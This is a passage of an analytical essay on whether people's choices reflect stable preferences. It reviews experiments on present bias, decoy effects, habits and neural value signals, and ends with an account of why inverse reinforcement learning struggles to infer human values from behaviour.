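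In week four, the students planned another round of work. They could give a 90% chance of counting either to this plan or to the choices they would make in week five. When neither option came with extra money, 47 of the 80 favoured the plan. In the earlier round, these 47 had cut their week-two work by an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for the others.

This is the experiment's best evidence that preferences changed. If a student had cut her work because of random slips, we would have no reason to expect her to want protection from doing so again. If she had cut it because she had learned something, she would want her later, better-informed choice to count. But if she expects to feel differently about the work when it is due, and prefers her present view, she has a reason to favour the plan. She may even maximise expected utility on both dates, which would make claims (a), (b) and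 (c) all true of her choices, but she doesn't have one lasting utility function.

The students didn't want this protection very much, though. 91% preferred to keep their flexibility when favouring the plan meant giving up 25 cents, and 90% favoured the plan when doing so earned them 25 cents. Augenblick and colleagues warn that their questions may not have been suited to measuring such small differences, and that it isn't clear how much the protection should have been worth. Field studies that Halevy cites also found limited demand. In one, 35% of people took up a pay scheme that committed them to working harder, and in another, 11% took up a savings account designed to make them stop smoking.

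Halevy also questioned whether the experiment had shown a difference between work and money. The students made their plans in a laboratory but revised them online, where doing the work may have felt different. The plans also had a 10% chance of counting, while the revisions had a 90% chance. In a replication without this imbalance, people planned significantly more work than they later chose, but only at high rates of exchange. These objections don't explain why the students who had cut their work most were the ones who favoured the plan, but they are a good reason not to rely on one experiment.

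A more recent online experiment measured present bias about both work and money. People chose how many typing jobs to do on each of three consecutive days, and received all their pay on the evening of the third day. On the first day, someone choosing work for that day faced immediate effort but delayed pay, whereas on the third day both were immediate. By comparing such choices, the researchers estimated β to be 0.70 for work and 0.95 for money. The estimate for money wasn't significantly different from 1.

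The participants also predicted their own later choices, and their predictions implied that they expected a β of 0.80 for work. They seem to have foreseen much of their present bias but not all of it, although the difference between 0.70 and 0.80 wasn't statistically significant. The estimate of 0.70 may exaggerate present bias, because the researchers excluded the people whose answers most often seemed unreasonable. They counted choosing less work for a later day than for today as unreasonable, but someone with the opposite of present bias would choose that way.

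### Averaging the published estimates

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In all the experiments, people divided a budget of money or work between two dates, as the Berkeley students did. Most of the estimates were below 1, but they varied widely.

The overall average was 0.99 when the researchers gave precise estimates more weight, and 0.95 when they also allowed the true value to differ between studies. They regard 0.95 as the best guess for now. But an overall average isn't very informative, because the results for money and work differ:

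| Average β | Money | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Giving precise estimates more weight | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Also allowing for differences between studies | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Correcting for selective reporting by extrapolation | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Correcting by two other methods | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.90 and 0.93 |

The corrections adjust for studies that researchers may have left unpublished. Estimates from small studies vary more by chance, but they should be too high about as often as too low. If researchers or journals hold back small studies that find no present bias, the published ones will overstate it. Imai and colleagues did find that less precise studies tended to report more present bias.

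The extrapolation method fits a line relating the estimates of β to their standard errors, and uses it to predict the β that a study with a standard error of zero would find. For work, that β is 0.99, and the line falls by about 0.02 for each extra 0.01 of standard error. A study with a standard error of 0.05 should therefore report a β of about 0.89 even if people have almost no present bias.

Imai and colleagues conclude that selective reporting is modest and that people are present-biased about work. They are probably right, since two of the three corrections leave β at 0.90 and 0.93. But the third correction, which is also reasonable, makes the bias disappear, and the averages for work come from only 24 estimates in nine studies.

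With money, people also showed more present bias when they received the "immediate" payment by the end of the session than when they only knew that it would arrive some time that day. So some of the experiments may have missed present bias because their immediate rewards didn't arrive soon enough.

An average β near 1 doesn't show that people keep to their plans. If half of them become more impatient than they planned and half become more patient, the average may be close to 1 even though nobody keeps to their plan.

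### When the choice is certain to count

In most of these experiments, each choice has only a small chance of counting. At Berkeley, each of the ten revised choices had a 9% chance. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, tested whether people are more tempted to put off work when they know their choice will count.

Online workers divided 360 short counting tasks between a Wednesday and the following Wednesday. They chose on the Monday beforehand and again on the first Wednesday, when the work was about to start. In the usual version of the experiment, each choice had a 10% chance of being carried out, and Reddinger estimated β at 0.895. In another version, the workers knew on the first Wednesday that that day's choice would be carried out, and β fell to 0.281. At that rate, an hour of work next week counts for about as much as 17 minutes today.

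Reddinger describes an older experiment with imaginary money that found a similar pattern. When the payments were certain, 82% of people preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30 weeks. When each payment had only an even chance of arriving, the figures were 39% and 33%, so the preference for immediate money almost disappeared.

Independence implies that the chance of a choice counting shouldn't affect what a person chooses. If a worker's choice has a 10% chance of counting, the other 90% of the time she gets the same schedule whatever she chooses. So if these results are right, they are evidence against (c) as well as against a lasting utility function. But the workers may have thought less about choices that probably wouldn't matter, and repeated roughly what they had said on Monday. That would fit the view that people do the best they can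 with limited attention.

If Reddinger is right, most experiments underestimate how tempted people are in daily life, where their choices usually do count. But the estimate of 0.281 is far below the others, and relying on it would be unwise until someone repeats the experiment.

### The same pattern without any waiting

Other experiments infer present bias from how people value delays of different lengths. People typically demand much more per month for a short wait than for a long one, a pattern called hyperbolic. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tests whether this pattern comes from how people feel about waiting or from the difficulty of the calculation.

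In one experiment, people valued payments such as "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking took off 4% and the money arrived immediately. The right answer is $50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.63, however impatient a person is. But people undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. Their apparent impatience fell as the number of shrinkings rose, and this decline was 86% as steep as the decline with the number of months in questions about real delays.

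Mistakes can produce this pattern. For example, someone who isn't sure how to do the calculation might answer halfway between the right value and $25.

| Times shrunk | Right value | Her answer | Yearly discount her answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $36.50 | 98% |
| 12 | $30.63 | $27.81 | 44% |
| 84 | $1.62 | $13.31 | 17% |

The true discount is about 39% for every 12 shrinkings, but she seems extremely impatient at first and then more and more patient. Someone who makes this mistake will sometimes choose a smaller amount over a larger one paid at the same time, so (a) is false for that choice.

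People who misjudged the shrunken payments tended to value delayed payments in a similar way. In another experiment, Enke and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their answers about delayed payments. Those who were certain discounted at a nearly constant rate. When the researchers wrote amounts or dates as sums to work out, such as "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for $40, the hyperbolic pattern got stronger.

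The main comparison used only the task each person saw first, and those who started with shrunken payments didn't yet know they would be asked about delays. This lessens the worry, which critics also raised about Oprea's boxes, that people confused the two tasks. But the delayed payments in this comparison were imaginary.

These results strongly favour error as an explanation of the hyperbolic pattern, but they don't explain why people change their plans. The Berkeley students divided the same tasks between the same two weeks both times, so the arithmetic was no harder when the work was due. Enke and colleagues likewise found that complexity doesn't distort estimates of present bias that come from delaying both payments by the same length of time.

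### How steady people's answers are

If people's preferences change, their answers to the same question should differ more after a month than after a few minutes. In Halevy's first experiment, 64 of 117 students wanted a different amount for waiting a week when he asked again four weeks later. In his second, 31 of 59 did after five weeks. Halevy reports that Meier and Sprenger found comparable stability among low-income taxpayers in the United States.

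Enke and colleagues had people fill in some lists twice in the same session. About 60% of the repeated answers differed, both for imaginary money and for real food vouchers. This is at least as high as the share of Halevy's students who changed their answers over a month. The comparison is rough, because the lists and the people were different and some of the delays were much longer. But it suggests that many of the students might have given a different answer the same afternoon, and that we shouldn't treat every change over a month as a change in what someone wants.

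Slips don't explain everything, since they should mostly cancel out in an average. In the first experiment, the students wanted an average of $103.68 in a week instead of $100 immediately, and four weeks later they wanted $104.92. In the second, the average rose from $103.27 to $104.41. Both increases were statistically significant, so something other than random error made the students less patient as the term went on. Their preferences may have changed, or they may have been running out of money. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask each question twice on each date and find out how much cash the students had.

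## Whether a single choice follows a ranking that exists before it

A student who abandons her plan may still pick what she most wants each time she chooses. But if we assign a utility of 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else, every choice maximises utility by definition. Critics therefore conclude that the claim that each choice is an optimisation is empty.

### Describing any behaviour as optimal

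In an online debate about this, one participant imagined a machine that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If A, B and C each have a single utility, no numbers fit these choices. But it is easy to find numbers that fit if we give separate utilities to "A when the alternative was B", "A when the alternative was C" and so on.

A defender of describing creatures as utility maximisers argued that the description is useful because it is so general. If it fits every creature, we can compare the values of very different creatures in the same terms.

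The comparison doesn't tell us anything new, though. Suppose one commuter drove north this morning and another drove south. The first one's utility function assigns a 1 to driving north this morning, and the second one's assigns a 1 to driving south, which only restates what we saw them do. Neither function predicts which road its owner will take tomorrow. This method also counts every mistake as something the person values, so if a driver misses her exit, missing it gets a 1. A theorem about inferring people's values shows that preferring simple descriptions won't solve the problem either.

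The critics are right about this version of the claim. We can test whether a choice is an optimisation only if we limit what the ranking may depend on. The limits shouldn't be too strict, because someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may reasonably want jam in the next one. Even the menu can matter for a good reason, because the other options can change what it means to choose one of them. The economist Amartya Sen described a person who won't take the last apple in a basket, because that would be greedy, but will take one if another would be left.

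The diner in a joke attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser is harder to excuse. He can have apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. The waitress then tells him there is also cherry, and he changes his order to blueberry.

### Adding an option that nobody should want

Regularity is the condition that adding an option to a menu never makes people more likely to choose one of the others. Suppose people choose x over y 50% of the time, but choose x 60% of the time once we add z, a worse version of x. No distribution over fixed rankings can produce this:

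- Any ranking that puts x above both y and z also puts x above y.
- So x can't come first among the three more often than it comes above y, and 60% is more than 50%.

The proof holds even if every person has a different ranking and each person's ranking varies from day to day, as long as the probability of each ranking doesn't depend on the menu. We can therefore test regularity by giving the short menu to one random group and the long menu to another. In this example, at least one person in ten would have chosen y if z hadn't been there.

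Regularity requires only that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* contrasts it with a stronger condition, that adding an option never changes the relative odds of choosing the others. A commuter who takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time might, when a blue bus is added, still take the train half the time and split her bus trips evenly. The odds of train against red bus then go from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates the stronger condition. She still satisfies regularity, because she takes neither the train nor the red bus more often than before. In 1977 the psychologist Duncan Luce could still write that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted.

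Five years later, *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reported that people violate it. The researchers asked 153 business students to choose between beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera films and television sets, and described each option with two numbers. For example, one beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality score of 50, while another cost $2.60 and scored 70. Some students also saw a decoy that cost $1.80 and scored 40. The decoy is clearly worse than the first beer, which has the same price and a higher score, but not clearly worse than the second, which costs more.

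Students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time. Yet the target, the option clearly better than the decoy, became more popular in 18 of 24 cases, by 9 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%, but this figure is rough because fewer than 40 students saw each decoy version of that choice.

The effect was much smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. They chose the target 56% of the time with the decoy and 53% of the time without it. In 69 cases a student chose the target only when the decoy was there, and in 48 cases only when it wasn't, which is only a marginally significant difference. Huber and colleagues think that many students repeated their earlier answers, which is plausible.

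They also considered several explanations for the effect. One is that adding an option with a score of 40 may make the gap between 50 and 70 look less important. If so, a decoy with a score of 30 should have helped the target more than one with a score of 40, but on average such extreme decoys helped no more than moderate ones. Another is that people compare options in pairs and are drawn to the easiest comparison, which the target wins.

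Someone who is exactly indifferent between two beers might use the decoy to break the tie, and so violate regularity without any change in her ranking. This could be true of a few students, but more than a fifth of them would have to have been indifferent for it to explain a rise like the one for the car.

### The dispute over decoys

The finding became famous, and other researchers reported similar effects with real products. *Deviations of rational choice* describes a study by Simonson and Tversky in which 36% of people chose a nice pen over $6, but 46% chose it when a plain pen was a third option.

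Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that decoys rarely have this effect unless numbers describe all the options. They ran 38 studies. Decoys significantly helped the target in four of the five cases in which people saw only numbers, and in two of the five in which people saw numbers along with pictures or descriptions. Decoys did not significantly help the target in any of the other 27 cases, in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one feature without a number. These 27 included attempts to repeat five published studies with realistic options, two of them by Simonson and Tversky.

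The clearest evidence comes from experiments that varied only how the options were presented. People saw a gamble's chance of winning as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as either a score or a photo.

| Target's share without and with the decoy | Numbers | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles with prizes of $197 and $516 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
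| Gambles with prizes of $12 and $33 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

With the photos, the decoy seems to have made the target less popular. This could be chance, and the fall didn't recur in a much larger online study. In a soft-drink tasting, the share of people who chose grape also fell, from 53% to 39%, when a watered-down grape drink was on offer too. Perhaps a bad version of an option can put people off the good version.

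*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) describes 91 further attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 reliably succeeded. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions again made the effect smaller.

Later work suggests that Frederick and colleagues were right that presentation matters, but that the attraction effect doesn't need numbers. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 2,293 people chose between goods such as laptops and paper towels, described with either numbers or graphs. The effect was robust across the conditions, though its strength depended on which format people saw. But a graph still shows a measured quantity, so it is closer to a number than to the taste of a drink.

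The strength of the effect also depended on the order of the options on the screen. Hasan and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which people had to pick the largest rectangle. The decoy helped the target in three of the four arrangements that put the two side by side, but hurt it when the competing option was between them. If people were following a ranking they already had, the order of the options shouldn't matter.

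Hasan and colleagues measured the target's share among people who chose either the target or its competitor. Castillo points out that researchers use the name "attraction effect" for two different things, only one of which violates regularity. Suppose the target and competitor each have a 50% share, and adding a decoy changes the shares to 48% for the target, 42% for the competitor and 10% for the decoy. The target now has 53% of the choices between the original two, but its share of all choices has fallen, so regularity holds.

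The averages also leave out differences between people. In an experiment in *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the target 52% of the time on average, but individual rates ranged from 38% to 68%. Only seven people had rates significantly different from 50%, and two of them favoured the competitor.

These experiments count most strongly against the view that each choice is optimal under changing preferences, at least in the form of the mixture model, which implies regularity. They also contradict (b) for some choices between options described numerically. Someone who believes in a lasting utility function can call the effect a mistake, but the decoy then has to push people's mistakes in one direction, because random slips that occur at the same rate for every menu won't explain it.

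The view that people do the best they can with limited information is easier to defend. Suppose a shopper knows nothing about two wines, so she thinks each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her. She expects each to be worth 50. Then she learns that the first is better than a third wine, about which she knew just as little. She should now expect the first to be worth about 67, so she should buy it rather than the second. The students had less to learn from a decoy, because they could already see each beer's price and quality, but some may not have known how much 20 points of quality were worth to them.

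The view that many choices maximise nothing explains the results at least as well. If people look for a reason to pick one option when asked to choose, a decoy gives them one. Choices that satisfy regularity are hardly evidence against this view, because random choices satisfy it too. Someone who picks at random chooses x half of the time from two options and a third of the time from three.

### Working for a reward one no longer wants

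Psychologists who study habits use a different limit on what counts as optimising. They assume that what an optimising person does should depend on how much she wants the result now, not on how often she has done the same thing before.

In their test, an animal or person first learns to do something for a reward, such as pressing a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the reward worthless, for example by letting the subject eat that food until it is full. Finally, the subject can press the lever again, but no food arrives, so it can't learn anything new from the result. If it presses less than it would for a food it still wants, its behaviour depends on the current value of the reward. If it presses just as much, it is acting out of habit.

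In 1982 the psychologist Adams reported such a test with rats that had pressed a lever for sugar pellets. He made the rats ill after they ate the pellets, so the pellets became worthless to them. Rats that had earned 100 pellets then pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as before.

It has been much harder to show this in people. In 2009, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty had people press buttons for sweets and crisps, then let them eat one of the two until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that food, while those who had trained for three days didn't. But in 2018, de Wit and others reported five failed attempts to produce stronger habits through longer training, including two repeats of the 2009 experiment. Four laboratories then ran a joint study, following a plan they had published in advance, and in 2022 reported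 no overall effect of longer training. Their exploratory analyses suggested that longer training strengthened habits only in people with little emotional stress, while more stressed people already acted out of habit after moderate training.

Researchers have had more success when they give people very little time. In 2019, Hardwick and others taught people which key to press for each of several symbols, then changed the correct key for some of the symbols. People who had practised for days often pressed the old key if they had to respond within about half a second, but mostly pressed the new one when they had longer.

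Habits also seem stronger in familiar places. In 2011, Neal and others gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much when it was stale as when it was fresh, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. When they had to eat with their non-dominant hand, they ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh.

If someone keeps eating popcorn she would rather leave, (a) is false of her behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who thinks every choice is optimal by the person's preferences at that moment, since she is ignoring those preferences. Someone who believes in a lasting utility function can call her behaviour a mistake. Someone who believes in limited minds can reply that it is rarely worth checking whether each mouthful is still enjoyable. The view that many choices maximise nothing gives the simplest explanation, but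 the test doesn't show whether she is following out-of-date values or, as in Miller and colleagues' model of habit, no values at all.

The failed experiments are modest evidence for the other side, because they suggest that after a few days of practice, people with time to think mostly stop working for things they no longer want. But three days of pressing a button is far less practice than twenty years of driving to work, so these experiments can't show how much of ordinary life is habit.

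### Looking for the ranking in the brain

If people rank their options before they choose, we might find signs of this in the brain. Researchers have looked mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes.

*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. Some cells in this area responded to the value of one of the juices on offer, others to which juice the monkey chose, and others to the value of the chosen juice. Small variations in the cells' activity correlated with variations in the monkey's choices. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, cells there also responded less to a smell that signalled a particular juice once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. We would expect this if the cells track how much the animal wants the juice at that moment.

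In people, nearby areas respond to money, pleasant smells, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes a study in which activity in one part of these areas tracked the rate at which people would exchange money for a look at an attractive face. Many researchers take this as evidence that the brain measures different rewards on a single scale.

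Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, suggest that the brain doesn't represent value at all. They argue that the economic concept of value itself limits what we can learn about value's basis in the brain. Economists infer utilities from a pattern of choices, and a person's choices can fit that pattern whatever mental process produces them.

Other explanations of the recordings are also hard to rule out. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of water, researchers infer that a drop of grape juice is worth three times as much to it as a drop of water, and look for cells that respond equally to both offers. But a monkey that wants two offers equally may also attend equally to both, get equally excited about them and prepare to lick equally hard. A cell that tracked any of these would also respond equally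 to both offers, and could be mistaken for one that tracks value.

To find out whether such cells affect choices, researchers have to interfere with them. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias a monkey's choices between juices, and *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* treats this as evidence that the brain computes and compares values. But stimulation could also bias a choice by drawing the monkey's attention to one juice.

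*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that experiments that damage or silence the orbitofrontal cortex have had conflicting results, and that other parts of the brain also carry value signals and affect decisions. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that silencing one part of the area did not affect choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the area for simple choices whose rewards they have already experienced. Its main function may be to predict what will happen. Some experiments with rats suggest that value signals in the area help the animal learn from rewards rather than directly determine what it chooses.

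The recordings are still some evidence against the view that many choices maximise nothing, at least for simple rewards like juice. They make it more likely that an animal compares how much it wants each option before it chooses. They don't help us decide between a lasting utility function and changing preferences, because either could produce a signal at the moment of choice.

If Hayden and Niv are right, we lose this evidence against the fourth view, but none of the other three is refuted. People could still choose as if they had a ranking, which is all the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires. We would only have less reason to think that an order of preference produced their choices, and (a) has no content unless one did.

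Even a clear value signal might not show that someone had a ranking before anyone asked her to choose. The monkeys in these experiments have tasted the juices many times, but a person choosing between cleaner air and a better computer may never have compared them before. Her brain might work out a value for each only when she hears the question. Slovic could accept that she then picks the option with the higher value and still maintain that she had no preference until someone asked.

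## Inferring what people value from what they choose

Websites and AI researchers try to work out people's rankings from their choices, whether or not people had a ranking before they chose. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, or reward inference. An observer, either a person or a program, records what someone does, assumes a model of how her values lead to her choices, and works out which values best explain what she did. The observer writes these values as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action she could take in each situation.

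If a designer only wants a program that can copy an expert driver, a wrong reward function does little harm as long as the program drives well. The error matters much more if the program is supposed to find out what the driver wants and help her get it.

The most common model is the exponential choice rule, in which people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Suppose a diner values either doughnuts or salad 1 more than the other, and an observer thinks both equally likely. With λ at 1, she picks the one she values more 73% of the time. He sees her eat doughnuts on two days and salad on a third. The probability of these choices is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 if she prefers doughnuts and 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 if she prefers salad. The first probability is 2.7 times the second, so he should now be 73% sure that she prefers doughnuts.

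This method allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If a smoker lights up every day but wishes she could quit, the method leads us to infer that she wants to smoke.

### One walk past a doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a woman called Alice who is walking to lunch. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the same shop is closer to where she started. If she wanted doughnuts all along, she walked further than she needed to, and if she wanted to eat at the café, she never got there.

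Someone with present bias who didn't foresee it could easily take this walk. Suppose that anything d steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + d). A doughnut is worth 10 to her when she eats it and −8 a step later, while the café's meal is worth 5 when she arrives and 5 a step later. The nearer doughnut shop is two steps away, the other is three and the café is five. When she sets out, they are worth:

- nearer doughnut shop: 10/3 − 8/4 ≈ 1.3
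- other doughnut shop: 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9
- café: 5/6 + 5/7 ≈ 1.5

She heads for the café. But at the door of the second doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 5/3 + 5/4 ≈ 2.9, so she goes in. If we didn't know what the café's meal was worth to her, we could infer that each half of it was worth between about 4.3 and 10.3. Below that range, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and above it, she would have walked past the second one. On this reading, she values the café more even though she ate a doughnut.

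But Alice may have wanted a doughnut and not known that the nearer branch was open. Or she may like the second branch better. An assistant planning her next lunch would take her to the doughnuts if it accepted either explanation, but would choose a route that avoids them if it thought she was present-biased.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that calculates how probable many combinations of values, beliefs, present bias and random error are, given what a person did. In one test, someone ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by a longer route that avoided temptation. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. Without present bias in the model, the result would have been that she preferred doughnuts.

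When 50 people judged the same case, 54% said that she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the program, but 27 out of 50 is about what we would expect from coin tosses. Their other experiments are more informative. After seeing the walker choose the café twice, 120 people rated temptation highest among several explanations for walks like Alice's. People without this background more often mentioned a false belief or a liking for one branch, and the program also assigned these a higher probability than temptation. These results show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but they can't show that either are right, because the walkers were imaginary and there was no fact about what they wanted.

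### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, won't reveal what a person values. They make the problem easier by assuming the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer only has to divide this behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the process, sensible or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour.

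Their argument has four steps:

1. Every reward function fits her behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces whatever she does.
2. Any account that fits contains a full description of her behaviour, since we can recover the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. So if we measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, no account can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
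3. Three absurd accounts are almost as simple as that. In one, she is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. In another, she is perfectly anti-rational, gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always picks the worst option. In the last, she values nothing, and the planner just lists what she does.
4. Every sensible account also has an opposite. If we reverse the sign of all her rewards and have the planner aim for the lowest total instead of the highest, she behaves exactly as before. The two minus signs make the program hardly any longer.

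Suppose the shortest program for her behaviour has a million characters, and applying a planner to a reward function takes 50. Then every account has at least 999,950 characters, because a shorter one plus those 50 would be a program for her behaviour with fewer than a million. If each absurd account is 100 characters longer than the shortest program, it is at most 150 characters longer than the simplest possible account.

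Armstrong and Mindermann think the true account is more complex than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it. The true account would have to specify which of her habits are biases and how strong each bias is in each situation. People disagree about which habits are biases, as Slovic and Tversky found when they asked about Allais's problems. Armstrong and Mindermann's view is plausible, but the fourth step doesn't depend on it, because even if the true account were the simplest, its opposite would be about as simple.

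The result does depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account takes one character, but they would need to know the true account first. Armstrong and Mindermann show that considering a program's running time doesn't solve the problem either.

A very weak assumption is enough to rule out the idea that people always choose what they like least, which nobody believes anyway. But that assumption doesn't help us choose between the explanations of Alice's walk, since all of them are sensible. It doesn't settle claim (a) either, because someone who departs from her own ranking may act exactly as she would if she had a different ranking and followed it.

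### Assumptions that would help

Inferring what people value from what they choose requires extra assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative" because they concern what it is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree on them.

Knowing how someone reached a decision would help us infer what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine another Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing as if he has it. She matches his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he would. These opposite aims lead to the same choice. If we could see that she had worked out her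 chances from the cards, we would know that she wanted the money. We could check how a computer program decided by reading its code, but to check how a person decided we would have to know what her brain activity represents, which is hard to establish even for a monkey choosing between juices.

The four views about how people choose are also assumptions of this kind. If people have one lasting utility function, an observer should treat Alice's detour as a mistake. If their preferences change, he should treat it as what she wanted at the time. If many choices maximise nothing, his calculation will still produce values, even though there may be none to find.

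One approach is to build every known bias into the model. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that we may have missed some important ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores how a program could learn a person's biases along with her values. Armstrong and Mindermann call this method a promising first try. They say it starts with a planner that is rational apart from random slips, then adapts the planner to fit what the person does.

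The program could also learn how someone plans from tasks where we already know what she wants, but only if she makes the same mistakes in other tasks. The Berkeley students' present bias about work didn't predict their present bias about money, so a program that learned a student's bias from her choices about payments could easily misjudge her choices about work.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make good use of limited time and attention. This would rule out the anti-rational planner, because finding the worst option takes as much effort as finding the best. But if observers can decide how much effort thinking takes after seeing a person's choices, they can still explain a great deal of behaviour in more than one way.

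A person's bias can help an observer infer her preferences, if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which someone can go for either of two prizes, worth 1 and 4 to her, but might fall into a hole on the way. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so the observer learns nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the prize she values more. But an observer who wrongly thought the optimist was rational would conclude that she wanted the prize far more than she does, or didn't mind falling.

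### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of human choice is exactly right, so an observer needs to know how much harm a small error can do. Skalse and Abate (2024) say in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the harm depends on which part of the model is wrong.

With the exponential rule, an observer who misjudges how often people slip will still rank their options correctly. Suppose someone picks soup over salad 88% of the time. The rule divides the difference in value by λ, so a lower λ means fewer slips. An observer who sets λ at 1 will infer that soup is worth 2 more than salad to this person, and one who sets it at 0.5 will infer a difference of 1, but both will rank soup above salad.

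An error about how she discounts the future can be much worse. Suppose the observer thinks that she discounts by 10% per step, and sees that she neither seeks nor avoids a certain room. This could be because nothing in the room matters to her, or because she gains 900 when she enters and loses 1,000 when she leaves a step later, which cancel out because 90% of 1,000 is 900. If she actually discounts by 9%, the second account implies that going in is worth 900 − 910 = −10 to her. With a gain of 900,000 and a loss of 1,000,000, it would be worth −10,000. So however small his error about her discount rate, some account that fits her behaviour under his model can be badly wrong.

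An observer's error about the results of her actions has a similar effect. Suppose she is indifferent to a gamble that the observer thinks she has a 10% chance of winning. She may not care about the result, or she may value winning at 900 and losing at −100, which averages to zero at those odds. If her chance of winning is really 11%, the second pair of values makes the gamble worth 10 to her.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already found that none of the standard models is robust to these two kinds of error. A model in which people always choose optimally isn't robust to any error, while the exponential rule is robust to many other kinds.

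These are worst cases, though. The observer is wrong about the room only if he settles on a strange account of it. Skalse and Abate suggest he might avoid this by ruling out some reward functions in advance, as long as he doesn't rule out the true one.

They also show that a tiny error in the record of what someone does can reverse the values inferred from it. The mistake may matter little, because the preferences involved can be very weak. Someone who barely prefers tea might choose it 50.25% of the time, and someone who barely prefers coffee might choose tea 49.75% of the time. An observer could easily confuse them, but neither would much mind getting the other drink.

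### When the model is right

Even a correct model of how someone chooses may not be enough to infer what she values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone who can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying the membership is worth −1 to her, exercising at the next step is worth −16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. She weights anything t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At first, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

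If she is resolute, she will buy the membership and exercise. If she doesn't foresee her change of mind, she will buy it and go home, and if she does, she won't buy it. So the observer has to know how she deals with the conflict as well as how she discounts. Skalse and Abate don't try to say which of these three models fits people best.

Suppose he knows that she doesn't foresee her change of mind, knows exactly how she discounts, and can watch her as often as he likes. At least two accounts still fit:

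| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values being fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| She likes being a member | 1 | −1 | 0 |

On either account, the best plan that starts with buying the membership is worth 1 to her at first, and exercising is worth −1 once she has bought it. So both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. But if we add up the rewards without discounting, exercising is best on the first account, with a total of 13, while buying the membership and going home is better on the second. An assistant therefore couldn't tell from her behaviour whether encouraging her to exercise would help her.

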